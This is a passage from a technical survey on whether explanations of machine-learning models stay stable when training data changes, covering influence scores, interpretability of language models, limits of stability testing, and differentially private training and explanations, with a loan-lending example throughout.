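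A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the records, so this design changes even more of the data than folds do. It suits a scientist who wants to know whether a finding would hold in a new sample. If the explanation responds smoothly to the data, its standard deviation over bootstrap samples is roughly √n times the typical effect of removing one record. Statisticians also use this relation to estimate sampling error from the effects of removing single records. If income's attribution had a standard deviation of 0.05 over bootstrap samples of the 100,000 loans, removing one loan would typically move it by about 0.05/316, or 0.00016, though the most influential loan could move it much further.

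### Training choices that make explanations steadier

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied which training choices reduce the change in explanations. They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, then changed the data and retrained from the same starting parameters. In two of the datasets, they added random noise to every training record. In the third, which covers life expectancy by country, the original model used only data from before 2012 and the new model used all years.

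Retraining moved the gradient much less when the model was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. On the life expectancy data, the average change was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a penalty of 0.001, and 0.003 with a penalty of 0.01. Part of this drop may only reflect scale, since smaller parameters give smaller gradients and so smaller differences between them. But weight decay also made the lists of top features agree more often, and those lists don't depend on scale.

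Smoother networks also made explanations steadier. The usual activation function, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. Replacing it with a rounded version, softplus, cut the average change in the gradient from 0.150 to 0.076. Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes over the data helped too. Meyer and colleagues recommend updating the old model on the new data, where possible, instead of training from scratch.

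The explanation method mattered even more. The table gives their results for a dataset of 9,871 credit applicants after they added noise to the training data.

| Explanation method | Applicants whose top 3 features and their signs stayed the same | Same for the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 7% | 1% |
| LIME | 18% | 7% |
| SHAP (sampling version) | 19% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 90% |

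LIME and this version of SHAP draw random samples of their own, which may account for some of their instability. SmoothGrad's lead doesn't hold in every setting. In the ImageNet experiment by Fel and colleagues, its ReCo was only 0.02, compared with 0.59 for RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image. A lender therefore has to measure the combination of model, data and method that it uses.

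Meyer and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the parameters θ can move:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d(D₁, D₂) / γ) + C

L limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, γ is the weight decay, and d is the total distance between the two datasets' records when matched as closely as possible. The bound explains why weight decay helps, but it can't serve as a certificate. Every input has length at most 1, so replacing one loan gives a d of at most 2. With L = 1 and γ = 0.001, the parameters could then move by 45, plus a constant C that the theorem doesn't specify. The distance d also ignores outcomes, so changing a loan from repaid to defaulted gives a d of zero. Meyer and colleagues present the bound as a guide to modelling choices, not as a tight numerical estimate.

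### Searching for the records that matter

A single record whose removal changes the explanation by more than τ disproves worst-case stability. Removing loans at random is a poor way to find such a record. If only one of the 100,000 loans has this effect, 100 random removals have a 0.1% chance of including it.

Artelt and Hammer (2024) offer a faster search in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*. Their algorithm trains the model on one record at a time, recomputes the explanation after each step, and assigns the change to the record just used. Averaging these changes over many random orders gives every record a score without a separate retraining for each. The explanation has to be a single number, such as the attribution of income in a lender's model.

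Artelt and Hammer tested this on how much rejected people would have to change, on average, to get a favourable decision (the average cost of recourse). They used two small datasets, one of 442 diabetes patients and one of 1,000 credit applicants. They removed 1% to 30% of the training records, starting with those the algorithm scored as raising this average most, and retrained. The average fell in almost all cases. Removing random records, or the records most valuable for accuracy, often raised it. A lender that checks only the loans that matter most for accuracy could therefore miss the ones that affect its explanations.

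The scores are estimates, because a record's effect during one training step can differ from the effect of leaving it out. Every removal in these experiments took out at least several records, so none tested the effect of removing just one. A lender could still use the scores to choose which loans to test, for example by retraining without each of the top 20 in turn. Worst-case stability fails if any of these removals moves the explanation by more than τ, but it could also fail if none does, because an untested loan might have a larger effect.

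### Features and circuits in language models

Nobody can afford to pretrain a large language model again for each document in its training data. In the studies below, researchers therefore kept the model fixed and reran only the explanation method.

One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognize. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data and the same model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 appeared under different seeds. They conclude that such a dictionary is one useful way to decompose the activity rather than a list of the features the model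 uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features, those likely to reappear, accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Many of these still reflected something reproducible, because different autoencoders found the same small subspace but divided it into features differently. A stability claim about the subspace might therefore hold even if the same claim about a single feature would fail.

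Neither study changed the data, but their results matter for any certificate that allows a fresh seed, because an explanation that changes with the seed alone can't qualify for it.

For circuits, researchers have varied the data by changing the prompts used to find the circuit. They usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.561 between circuits from bootstrap samples of the prompts. At that index, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Agreement was lower in larger models and higher when the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling them.

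Some of this variation comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on four language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and used each set to search for a circuit. A new method, CEAP, found more consistent circuits than the established EAP-IG, and they were about as faithful to the model. The researchers also found that differently worded prompt templates activate different circuits, so mixing templates can make a circuit look unstable when the prompts are activating several circuits.

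Even a fixed circuit gets different scores on different test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured this variation by repeatedly comparing a circuit's faithfulness on two resamples of a 200-prompt test set. In the median experiment, 95% of the differences were below 5.6 points. If removing a record changes a circuit's faithfulness by less than that, a test of this size can't distinguish the effect from noise.

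A developer can therefore rerun circuit searches, autoencoder training and often fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Leaving out one fine-tuning example at a time is feasible if the dataset is small. For pretraining data, researchers can run the experiment on small models, but they would have to assume the result holds for large ones.

### Why passing a test proves little

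One large change is enough to disprove stability. It is harder to say how much confidence a lender can take from a series of small changes. Kim and Barber studied this for black-box tests, in which the tester can run the training algorithm but can't use knowledge of how it works. In each round, the tester builds a dataset, chooses a seed, runs the algorithm and examines the output, and can use earlier results to design the next round. After the last round, the tester decides whether to declare the algorithm stable.

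The test is for their distribution-based version of stability, in which a change larger than τ has probability at most α. They require the test to be valid without assumptions. For every unstable combination of algorithm and distribution, the probability of wrongly declaring it stable must be at most some level q, such as 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it correctly recognizes a stable algorithm. (Kim and Barber write ε, δ and α for τ, α and q.)

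Their results concern predictions, but they also apply to explanations, because training a model and then returning the attribution of income is also an algorithm that turns a dataset into a function from applicants to numbers.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, added a limit on computing. If B is the total number of records used over all training runs, then B/n is the number of full trainings, and

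power ≤ q · ((1 − α\*) / (1 − α))^(B/n)

where α\* is the true probability of a change larger than τ. The bound is most generous for a perfectly stable algorithm, with α\* = 0. The table shows what it allows in that case with q = 5%.

| Full trainings | Highest possible power, α = 0.05 | Highest possible power, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 5.5% |
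| 20 | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 65% | 8.3% |
| 59 | 100% | 9.0% |
| 299 | 100% | 100% |

A tester who ignored the algorithm and declared it stable at random 5% of the time would have a power of 5%. A test using five retrainings has hardly more power. The developer of a large language model might manage one or two full pretraining runs, so a valid black-box test would be almost worthless.

A few runs can't rule out a rare failure. A sabotaged copy of a stable pipeline could give absurd explanations for just over 5% of seeds. Because the copy is unstable, a valid test may pass it at most 5% of the time. But ten trainings have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all the bad seeds, in which case the test can't distinguish the copy from the original. The test must therefore pass the copy at least about 60% as often as it passes the original, so it can pass the original at most 0.05/0.95¹⁰, or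 about 8.4%, of the time.

Unlimited computing would not solve the problem, because the lender also has limited data. Kim and Barber prove a bound of the same form in which the exponent is roughly the number of separate datasets of size n that can be made from the available records. A lender with 100,000 loans that wants to test stability at n = 100,000 has enough for only one. The test's power is then at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, however many times the lender retrains the model.

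A sabotaged copy also shows why this bound holds. Suppose the copy misbehaves only when it trains on exactly 100,000 loans and one of them has an income of 41,327.18, a figure that appears in slightly more than 5% of datasets of that size. The lender's data then has a nearly 95% chance of not containing such a loan, in which case the tester would have to guess the exact figure to expose the problem.

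Luo and Barber show that guessing works only if the tester can try nearly every possible value. The tester can easily try both loan outcomes, repaid and not repaid. But even if each of the 20 features had only ten possible values, there would be 10²⁰ possible applications, too many to try. Applications with unknown outcomes also count as data, so another 100,000 of them would make a second dataset and raise the limit on power from 5.3% to 5.5%. To remove the limit, the lender would need 59 datasets, or 5.9 million applications.

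Kim and Barber also show that knowing what kind of model the algorithm produces hardly helps the tester. The bound stays almost the same even if the tester knows that every model is linear and can read its weights, because the tester still doesn't know how the algorithm computes those weights from the data.

The lender could use its 100,000 loans to run a useful test for a smaller training set. It could split them into 59 groups of 1,694, train on each group with and without one loan, and compare the two explanations for a fresh applicant each time. Kim and Barber prove that this simple design is often the best possible. If no explanation changed by more than τ, the lender could declare the pipeline stable for training sets of 1,694 loans. It would need a further argument to extend that result to 100,000.

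### What sampling can show about one dataset

These limits apply to claims about an algorithm on data drawn from an unknown distribution. An applicant may care only about the 100,000 loans that the lender used. Kim and Barber suggest that a version of stability tied to the observed data may be easier to test, but leave the question open. Ordinary random sampling is enough to estimate the share of existing loans whose removal matters.

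The lender fixes the applicant and the seed, picks 59 loans at random and retrains without each one. Let τ be the furthest the explanation moves in any of these retrainings. If more than 5% of all loans could move the explanation further than τ, the chance that none of the 59 was among them would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is under 5%. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95,000 of its loans move this explanation by no more than τ. With 194 retrainings, it could make the same statement for 1,000 applicants at once, as long as it chose the applicants beforehand.

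This takes far less computation than 100,000 retrainings, but the result is weaker than an average-case certificate, which holds for every possible dataset. The result covers only one seed and removals from the current data, and the measurement has to be repeated whenever the lender updates the data.

Sampling is of little use for measuring worst-case stability. To have a 95% chance of testing one particular loan, the lender would have to retrain 95,000 times, leaving out a different loan each time. Even leaving out each of the 100,000 loans in turn would measure stability only for this dataset, seed and set of applicants. A guarantee for every dataset requires a proof about the algorithm. Such proofs exist for simple methods like nearest neighbours and ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For more complex models, developers can add a training step that provably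 affects stability or privacy.

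## Training the model with differential privacy and explaining it afterwards

If a lender trains its model with differential privacy, every explanation that depends only on that model and the application is certified with the model's ε and δ, however many applicants ask for one. The lender does not need to analyse the explanation method.

### Why explanations inherit the guarantee

Let M(D) be the model that private training produces from the data D, and let g be any procedure that turns a model into an explanation for a given applicant. For a set S of explanations, let T be the set of all models that g turns into an explanation in S. Then

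Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

Each equality writes the same event in two ways, and the inequality is the guarantee for the model. The proof does not limit what g returns, so g can return a list of a million explanations, and the whole list satisfies the guarantee with the original ε and δ. If g draws random samples of its own, as LIME does, the proof holds for each possible draw and therefore on average. The only requirement is that g stays the same when D changes to D′.

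### How DP-SGD trains a private model

Ordinary training takes a small batch of records, computes for each one the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and moves the parameters a little way against the average gradient. A single strange record can have a huge gradient and pull the model towards itself. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) changes the procedure as follows:

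1. Form a batch by including each record independently with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately, and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the shrunken gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
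5. Repeat for the planned number of steps, and calculate the total ε and δ for all of them.

The shrinking, usually called clipping, ensures that removing one record changes the sum in step 3 by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C. For step 5, developers use a program called a privacy accountant. It gives a much smaller total than general composition rules do, because each record is absent from most batches and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

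The noise in step 3 doesn't depend on the batch size, so it matters less in a large batch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used DP-SGD to train a billion-parameter language model of the same name, with σ set to about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Over a billion coordinates, the noise in the averaged gradient then has a total length of about 0.04C. With batches of 1,000, it would be about 19C, while the averaged gradient without noise can't be longer than C.

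DP-SGD also rules out some standard components of neural networks. Batch normalization rescales each record using the average and spread of its batch, so one record can affect the gradients of all the others, and clipping no longer limits its total effect. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, found batch normalization in all three image classifiers they wanted to train privately, and replaced it with a version that rescales each image separately.

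### The loan example with logistic regression

For a simple model, the lender can train in the ordinary way and add noise once at the end. Suppose it fits a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum w·x into a probability of repayment. The lender chooses the weights w that minimize

J(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default, n is 100,000, and the penalty λ on large weights is 0.01. Every input has length at most 1, so the gradient of each loan's term in the sum has length at most 1 too.

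Let w be the best weights for D, and w′ the best weights after one loan has been replaced. At w′, the gradient of the new J is zero. The old J differs from it in a single term, so its gradient at w′ has length at most 2/n. The penalty makes J curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, which means that the gradient at w′ is at least λ‖w − w′‖. Putting the two together,

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2/(λn) = 2/(0.01 × 100,000) = 0.002

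If the lender removes a loan and still divides by 100,000, the limit is half as large, so 0.002 covers both kinds of neighbour.

The standard formula for Gaussian noise, valid for ε below 1, gives the standard deviation that each weight needs:

0.002 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε = 0.002 × 4.84 / 0.5 ≈ 0.019

The lender adds this noise once, and the privacy guarantee then covers all later explanations. Lowering δ to OpenDP's suggested 2^−50, which is much safer, raises the noise only to 0.033.

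Suppose the public baseline is an application with every scaled feature at zero. SHAP then attributes w_j·x_j to feature j, and the noise in that attribution is 0.019 times the size of x_j. If income contributes 0.200 to an applicant's score, savings contribute 0.195, and both features have the value 0.25, the noise has a 23% chance of reversing their order. If the gap were 0.02 instead of 0.005, the chance would be about 0.2%. The noise typically changes the predicted probability of repayment by less than half a percentage point.

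The same noise affects every applicant's explanation. If it lowers the weight on income, every explanation will understate income's importance, and averaging over many applicants won't reveal the error.

The lender needs the noise only for privacy, because even without it no single loan can move any applicant's attribution vector by more than 0.002. This limit is a worst-case stability certificate with τ = 0.002 and no exceptions.

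Both certificates depend on a large dataset and a strong penalty. With 1,000 loans, the noise would be 1.9 per weight and swamp most explanations. Both certificates also assume that the software finds the exact minimum. If it stops where the gradient of J still has length 0.000001, each set of weights can be off by 0.0001, so the lender has to raise the sensitivity from 0.002 to 0.0022.

Logistic regression suits this approach because its weights are almost an explanation in themselves. Explainable boosting machines are more flexible and have the same advantage. They learn a curve for each feature and add up the values, so a lender can show an applicant where they fall on the income curve. Nori and colleagues published a differentially private version in 2021. The lender can smooth a jagged curve by hand without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't look at the loan data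 while doing so.

### Where the inheritance breaks

The proof fails if g uses the training data again, most commonly as a reference dataset. If the lender takes the background rows for SHAP or the quartiles for LIME from its 100,000 loans, replacing a loan changes both the model and the explanation method, and the noise hides only the change to the model. The lender can instead use public or invented applications, or use part of the privacy budget to compute a differentially private summary of the loans.

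In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) explain the decisions of private random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. Their method selects the best of the trees that voted for the winning decision and merges the conditions they applied to the person, such as "no missed payment last month", into one list. They state that the lists have the same ε as the forest by post-processing. But post-processing must not use the training data again, and one of the criteria for the best trees is accuracy on that data, so a single record can decide which trees contribute to the explanation. Their membership inference attack could not have detected this, because they ran it on the forests and not on the explanations. Measuring accuracy on separate data, as they already do for their other data-based criteria, would fix the proof.

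Tuning causes a similar problem before the explanation begins. If the lender trains ten private models with different settings, each with ε = 0.5, basic composition gives a total ε of 5. One loan could then change the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 by up to 0.99. Using the loans again to find the most accurate of the ten models raises the total further. The lender can avoid this by choosing the settings on public data or fixing them in advance.

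Sinha and colleagues chose VaultGemma's settings using many smaller experiments, including seven training runs with different learning rates for each configuration. Their privacy calculation covers only the final run. If the experiments used the same text, a complete calculation would have to include them, although a handful of settings probably carries very little information about any one sequence.

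An explanation can also lose the model's privacy guarantee if it comes from a second model. A lender might train a small decision tree on the same loans because its rules are easy to read, and show those rules to applicants as the explanation. The rules would have no privacy guarantee, because the tree was trained directly on the loans without differential privacy. The lender could keep the guarantee by training the tree on the private model's predictions for invented applications, without using the loans again.

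### What private training does to explanations

The certificate does not show whether the explanations remain useful. Manna and Sett tested this on chest X-rays of patients with tuberculosis, patients with pneumonia and healthy people, 2,000 of each. They trained three kinds of image classifier with DP-SGD at six values of ε from 0.4 to 10, and compared each private classifier with a non-private one of the same design.

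They compared explanations only where both classifiers gave the same diagnosis. The disagreement score is the share of pixels that count for the diagnosis in one explanation and against it in the other. They rejected explanations with a score above 15%. For the rest, the privacy invariance score is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two explanations' rankings of the pixels that count in favour of the diagnosis. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

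Two of the five explanation methods, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, had disagreement scores above 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Grad-CAM failed the test on 30% to 40% of the images. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient passed on every image, but the plain gradient couldn't have failed, because Manna and Sett used its absolute value, which removes the sign. Among the methods that passed, the average privacy invariance score was at most 0.32, which means the two explanations put at most about two thirds of pixel pairs in the same order. Results on the CIFAR-10 photographs were similar.

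Manna and Sett conclude that the usual explanation methods don't work with private models, and they recommend adding noise to the explanations of a non-private model instead. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they don't compare two non-private classifiers with each other, and retraining alone can change explanations a great deal. The scores were poor at ε = 10 as well as at ε = 0.4, as one would expect if much of the difference came from retraining rather than the privacy noise. The private classifiers also trained for 50 passes over the data, while the non-private ones needed at most 16.

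Two of their figures are also inconsistent with each other. They report that almost all the private classifiers were about as accurate as the non-private ones, which were right about 96% of the time. Two classifiers that accurate must agree on more than 90% of images, but agreement was above 50% in only about 70% of cases. Their privacy guarantee is also weak, because δ is 0.001. With about 6,000 images, a scheme that publishes five randomly chosen X-rays would satisfy it.

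Allana and colleagues, using tabular data, also found that explanations changed, but the size of the change didn't depend on ε. They trained forests of 10, 100 and 1,000 trees at values of ε from 0.001 to 1 and compared the features in the private and non-private explanations. The Jaccard index of the two sets of features was between 0.39 and 0.87 with 10 trees and between 0.88 and 1 with 1,000 trees. Even when a feature appeared in both explanations, its thresholds (such as the income above which a condition applies) differed noticeably.

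ε made no difference because the training algorithm picks the features and thresholds in each tree at random, without looking at the data, and uses the data only to label the ends of the branches. Two forests therefore have different conditions whatever the privacy level. Explanations from large forests are so long that they include most of the features, so the high overlap with 1,000 trees isn't a sign of stability. On two of the four datasets, the non-private forests were only about as accurate as a model that always predicts the most common answer, so there was little for the privacy noise to damage.

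Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, did find an effect of ε. In federated learning, several clients train on their own data and send only models to a central server. Here 20 simulated clients trained decision trees to predict household energy use. At each split in a tree, the algorithm chose a condition at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε · gain / (2 · sensitivity)), where the gain measures how well the condition separates the data. A small ε therefore makes the choice almost uniform.

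Humidity in one room was the most important feature without differential privacy and at every ε except the smallest, 0.01. At that level, importance spread out over many features and their ranking changed. In one prediction, the outdoor temperature dropped from the leading features into a group of 13 minor ones. The prediction error rose by only 1.18%, so a developer who watched only the error would have missed the change in the explanations.

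These values of ε apply to each split, so they are not comparable with the others. The total ε is ten times as large for a tree with ten levels of splits, and a thousand times as large for 100 such trees trained on the same data, so 0.01 per split becomes 10. The published algorithm also takes its candidate thresholds from the values in the data. A tree can then use the exact humidity from one record as a threshold, which would be impossible without that record, so the algorithm does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

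### Language models trained privately from the start

VaultGemma's certificate has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, and it protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two datasets count as neighbours if blanking out one sequence turns one into the other, which is close to removing the sequence but keeps the number of sequences fixed. The model seems to have no successor yet. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used it as the example of a privately pretrained model. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) cited it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

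The guarantee applies to a single sequence, so it is weaker for long documents, which fill several sequences, and for repeated ones, since the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven sequences, ε becomes 14, which guarantees practically nothing. The certificate doesn't cover the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because Google built it without differential privacy. The δ is also large for a dataset of this size. The 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, and δ is about 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, instead of far below it.

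This certificate covers any interpretability result that researchers compute from VaultGemma's weights alone. If they find a circuit for some behaviour, blanking out one training sequence could have changed the probability of finding it from 12% to 88% at most. This limit is loose, but it applies to every circuit, feature and attribution that anyone ever extracts this way. The certificate still holds after fine-tuning on other data, although it doesn't protect the fine-tuning examples.

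Most interpretability methods also need text to run through the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns its features from the model's activity on millions of passages. If those passages come from the pretraining data, they are a reference dataset and the explanation no longer inherits the model's privacy guarantee, so researchers should use text from elsewhere. Google released the result of only one training run, and a second run could give a different circuit without violating the guarantee.

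The certificate does help researchers judge where a fact stored in the model came from. In the blog post that accompanied VaultGemma's release, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't store a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can store one that appears in many. When researchers find a fact stored in VaultGemma, they therefore have some reason to think that it appeared in more than one sequence. Sinha and colleagues tested the model on about a million training passages and found no sign that it could continue any of them from memory, while every non-private Gemma model could continue some.

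### Can a private model's explanation stand in for another model's?

A lender might want to keep its accurate non-private model for decisions and use a private copy only for explanations. An applicant would then get reasons from a model that didn't make the decision. Manna and Sett's results show how much the two models' explanations can differ even when both reach the same answer. The private model's explanations may describe that model accurately, but the applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision.

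The arrangement also protects less than it appears to, because the non-private model's decisions can themselves reveal who was in the training data. If the lender tries to improve the arrangement by releasing an explanation only when the two models agree, the certificate no longer holds, because whether an explanation is released then depends on the non-private model.

Language models trained with and without differential privacy can differ in factual accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims against the real articles. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims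 were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is larger. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have been trained on these articles, scored 39.1%.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught invented facts to GPT-2 with DP-SGD. At ε = 30, the pretrained model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none. Researchers who study how VaultGemma recalls facts may therefore find that the mechanism is weaker or absent for many facts that an ordinary model knows. Private fine-tuning, by contrast, had no significant effect on facts that a different model had learned in ordinary pretraining, so explanations of how a model recalls such facts are more likely to carry over.

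A private explanation can replace a non-private one when the size of the difference between them is known. In the logistic regression example, the lender can publish the standard deviation of the noise without weakening the guarantee. It can then tell an applicant whose income has the value 0.25 and a private attribution of 0.200 that the attribution without noise is between about 0.190 and 0.210, with 95% confidence. DP-SGD gives no such interval for a neural network, because noise early in training can move the parameters towards a different solution. The lender should therefore use the private neural network for its decisions too, so that applicants get explanations of the model used to assess them.

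## Adding noise to the explanation itself

A lender can also train its model in the ordinary way and add random noise to each explanation before releasing it. This doesn't affect the accuracy of the model's decisions, but it is hard to work out how much noise a guarantee about the training data requires.

### Noise calibrated to sensitivity

The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each feature's attribution. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with scale

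b = Δ₁ / ε

Here the sensitivity Δ₁ is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in the attributions when one record changes. The noise density at t is proportional to e^(−|t|/b), so changing one record changes the density of any released explanation by a factor of at most e^(Δ₁/b), which equals e^ε. The guarantee holds with δ = 0.

The lender has already used the Gaussian mechanism on the weights of its logistic regression. In general, this normally distributed noise has standard deviation

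σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε below 1. Δ₂ is the sensitivity measured as the length of the change. With 20 features, Δ₁ can be up to √20 times as large as Δ₂, so Gaussian noise is usually smaller when there are many features.

Both formulas need a bound on sensitivity that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, which is hard to prove for an attribution. A training record affects the attribution through the whole training algorithm, and an arbitrary algorithm could produce opposite explanations depending on whether the training data includes one particular loan. A lender that knows nothing more about its algorithm has to assume this worst case. In the loan example, the attribution vector has length at most 1, so opposite explanations can differ by 2, and the noise on each feature needs a standard deviation of 2 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 19. That much noise would make the explanation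 useless to an applicant.

Shrinking the explanations doesn't help. If the lender shortened every vector to length 0.1, the sensitivity, the noise and the signal would all fall tenfold. Differential privacy has to protect every record in every dataset, so neither a series of retrainings nor an average-case certificate gives a usable sensitivity.

To get a privacy guarantee by adding noise, the lender needs a proof of worst-case stability. Such a proof exists for regularized logistic regression. It limits the change in any attribution vector to 0.002, so the noise needed for one explanation is only about 0.019 per feature.

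The noise each explanation needs grows with the number of explanations. A thousand attribution vectors form one long vector of 20,000 numbers, and one loan can move it by up to √1,000 × 0.002, or 0.063. For the whole set to satisfy the original ε and δ, every attribution needs noise of about 0.6. If the lender adds noise to the model's weights instead, as in the previous section, it needs to do so only once, however many explanations it releases.

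| What the lender does | Sensitivity of one vector | Noise per feature, 1 explanation | Noise per feature, 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to explanations, with no stability proof | 2 | 19 | 613 |
| Adds noise to explanations of the logistic regression | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.61 |
| Adds noise once to the weights of the logistic regression | 0.002 | at most 0.019 | at most 0.019 |

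Noise on the explanation therefore suits a lender that publishes very few of them, such as one global ranking of features a year.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an applicant who asks twice about the same decision gets two different explanations, which undermines the idea that either gives the true reasons. An applicant who asks 100 times can also average the explanations and reduce the noise tenfold. The lender can avoid both problems by storing the first noisy explanation and returning it every time.

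### A private local linear explanation

Patel and colleagues put the noise inside the calculation of the explanation. Their method resembles LIME, but it uses real records from a reference dataset instead of artificial inputs. Let u₁, …, u_m be the m reference records, f(uᵢ) the model's output for each, x the applicant and rᵢ the distance from uᵢ to x. The explanation is the vector v, of length at most 1, that minimizes

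L(v) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ω(rᵢ) · (v·(uᵢ − x) − f(uᵢ))²

This fits a linear function to the model's outputs. The weight function ω gives more influence to records near the applicant, so v describes the model's behaviour there.

Patel and colleagues minimize L with noisy gradient steps, much as DP-SGD trains a model. Instead of clipping, they choose the weight function so that one reference record can change the gradient only slightly. The record uᵢ contributes

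(2/m) · ω(rᵢ) · (v·(uᵢ − x) − f(uᵢ)) · (uᵢ − x)

Since v has length at most 1 and the model's output lies between −1 and 1, the bracket with the prediction error is at most rᵢ + 1. The last factor has length rᵢ. The whole contribution is therefore at most c/m, for a chosen constant c, if

ω(r) ≤ c / (2r(r + 1))

for every distance r. They prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A weight of 1/r, for example, fails because it falls too slowly for distant records. (They also give e^(−r²) as a weight that satisfies the condition with c = 1, but at r = 1 it is 0.37 and the limit is 0.25. It needs c of about 1.53, and so about 53% more noise.)

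With c = 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from any vector v of length at most 1.
2. Compute the gradient of L and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate.
3. Take a step against the noisy gradient. If v is now longer than 1, shrink it to length 1.
4. Repeat for T steps in total and release the last v.

The noise in step 2 has standard deviation

σ = (1/(mε)) · √(16T · ln(e + √T·ε/δ) · ln(T/δ))

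With 100,000 reference records, 300 steps and the loan example's ε and δ, this is about 0.021 per coordinate at each step, while the gradient without noise has length at most 1.

For the best choice of T, the expected value of L provably exceeds its minimum by at most order √d · log(m)/(mε), where d is the number of features, ignoring a factor that depends on δ. At the same ε, the explanation therefore gets better with a larger reference dataset and worse with more features.

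Patel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, using 1,000 randomly chosen inputs from each and δ = 10^−6. The table shows how far L was above its minimum, on average.

| Reference dataset | Excess at ε = 0.01 | Excess at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12,156 photographs of faces | 0.014 | 0.0022 |
| 8.8 million film reviews | 0.0027 | 0.00043 |
| 1,494,974 census records | 0.0057 | 0.00026 |

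These small figures are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of L. If most reference records are far from the input, their weights are small, and even an all-zero explanation has a small L. For example, at a distance of 10, the largest weight allowed with c = 1 is 0.0045.

For film reviews at ε = 0.1, an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words in the private explanations were also in LIME's top five, and 2.6 were in the top five of another non-private method. The explanations of face images, which highlight pixels, seemed meaningful to Patel and colleagues when ε was above 0.07.

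### Reusing earlier explanations

Each of these values of ε covers a single explanation. Answering 1,500 queries at ε = 0.01 each would give a total ε of about 2.3, even under the sharper composition rule. Patel and colleagues reduce this total by using explanations they have already released, which adds nothing to ε because those explanations are already differentially private.

If a new input is close enough to one that the algorithm has already explained, the algorithm returns the old explanation with no further privacy loss. The old explanation provably fits the new input almost as well. The distance allowed is log(T)/√T, where T is the number of steps, which gives 0.33 for 300 steps. The lender's applications all have length at most 1, so quite different applicants could receive identical explanations.

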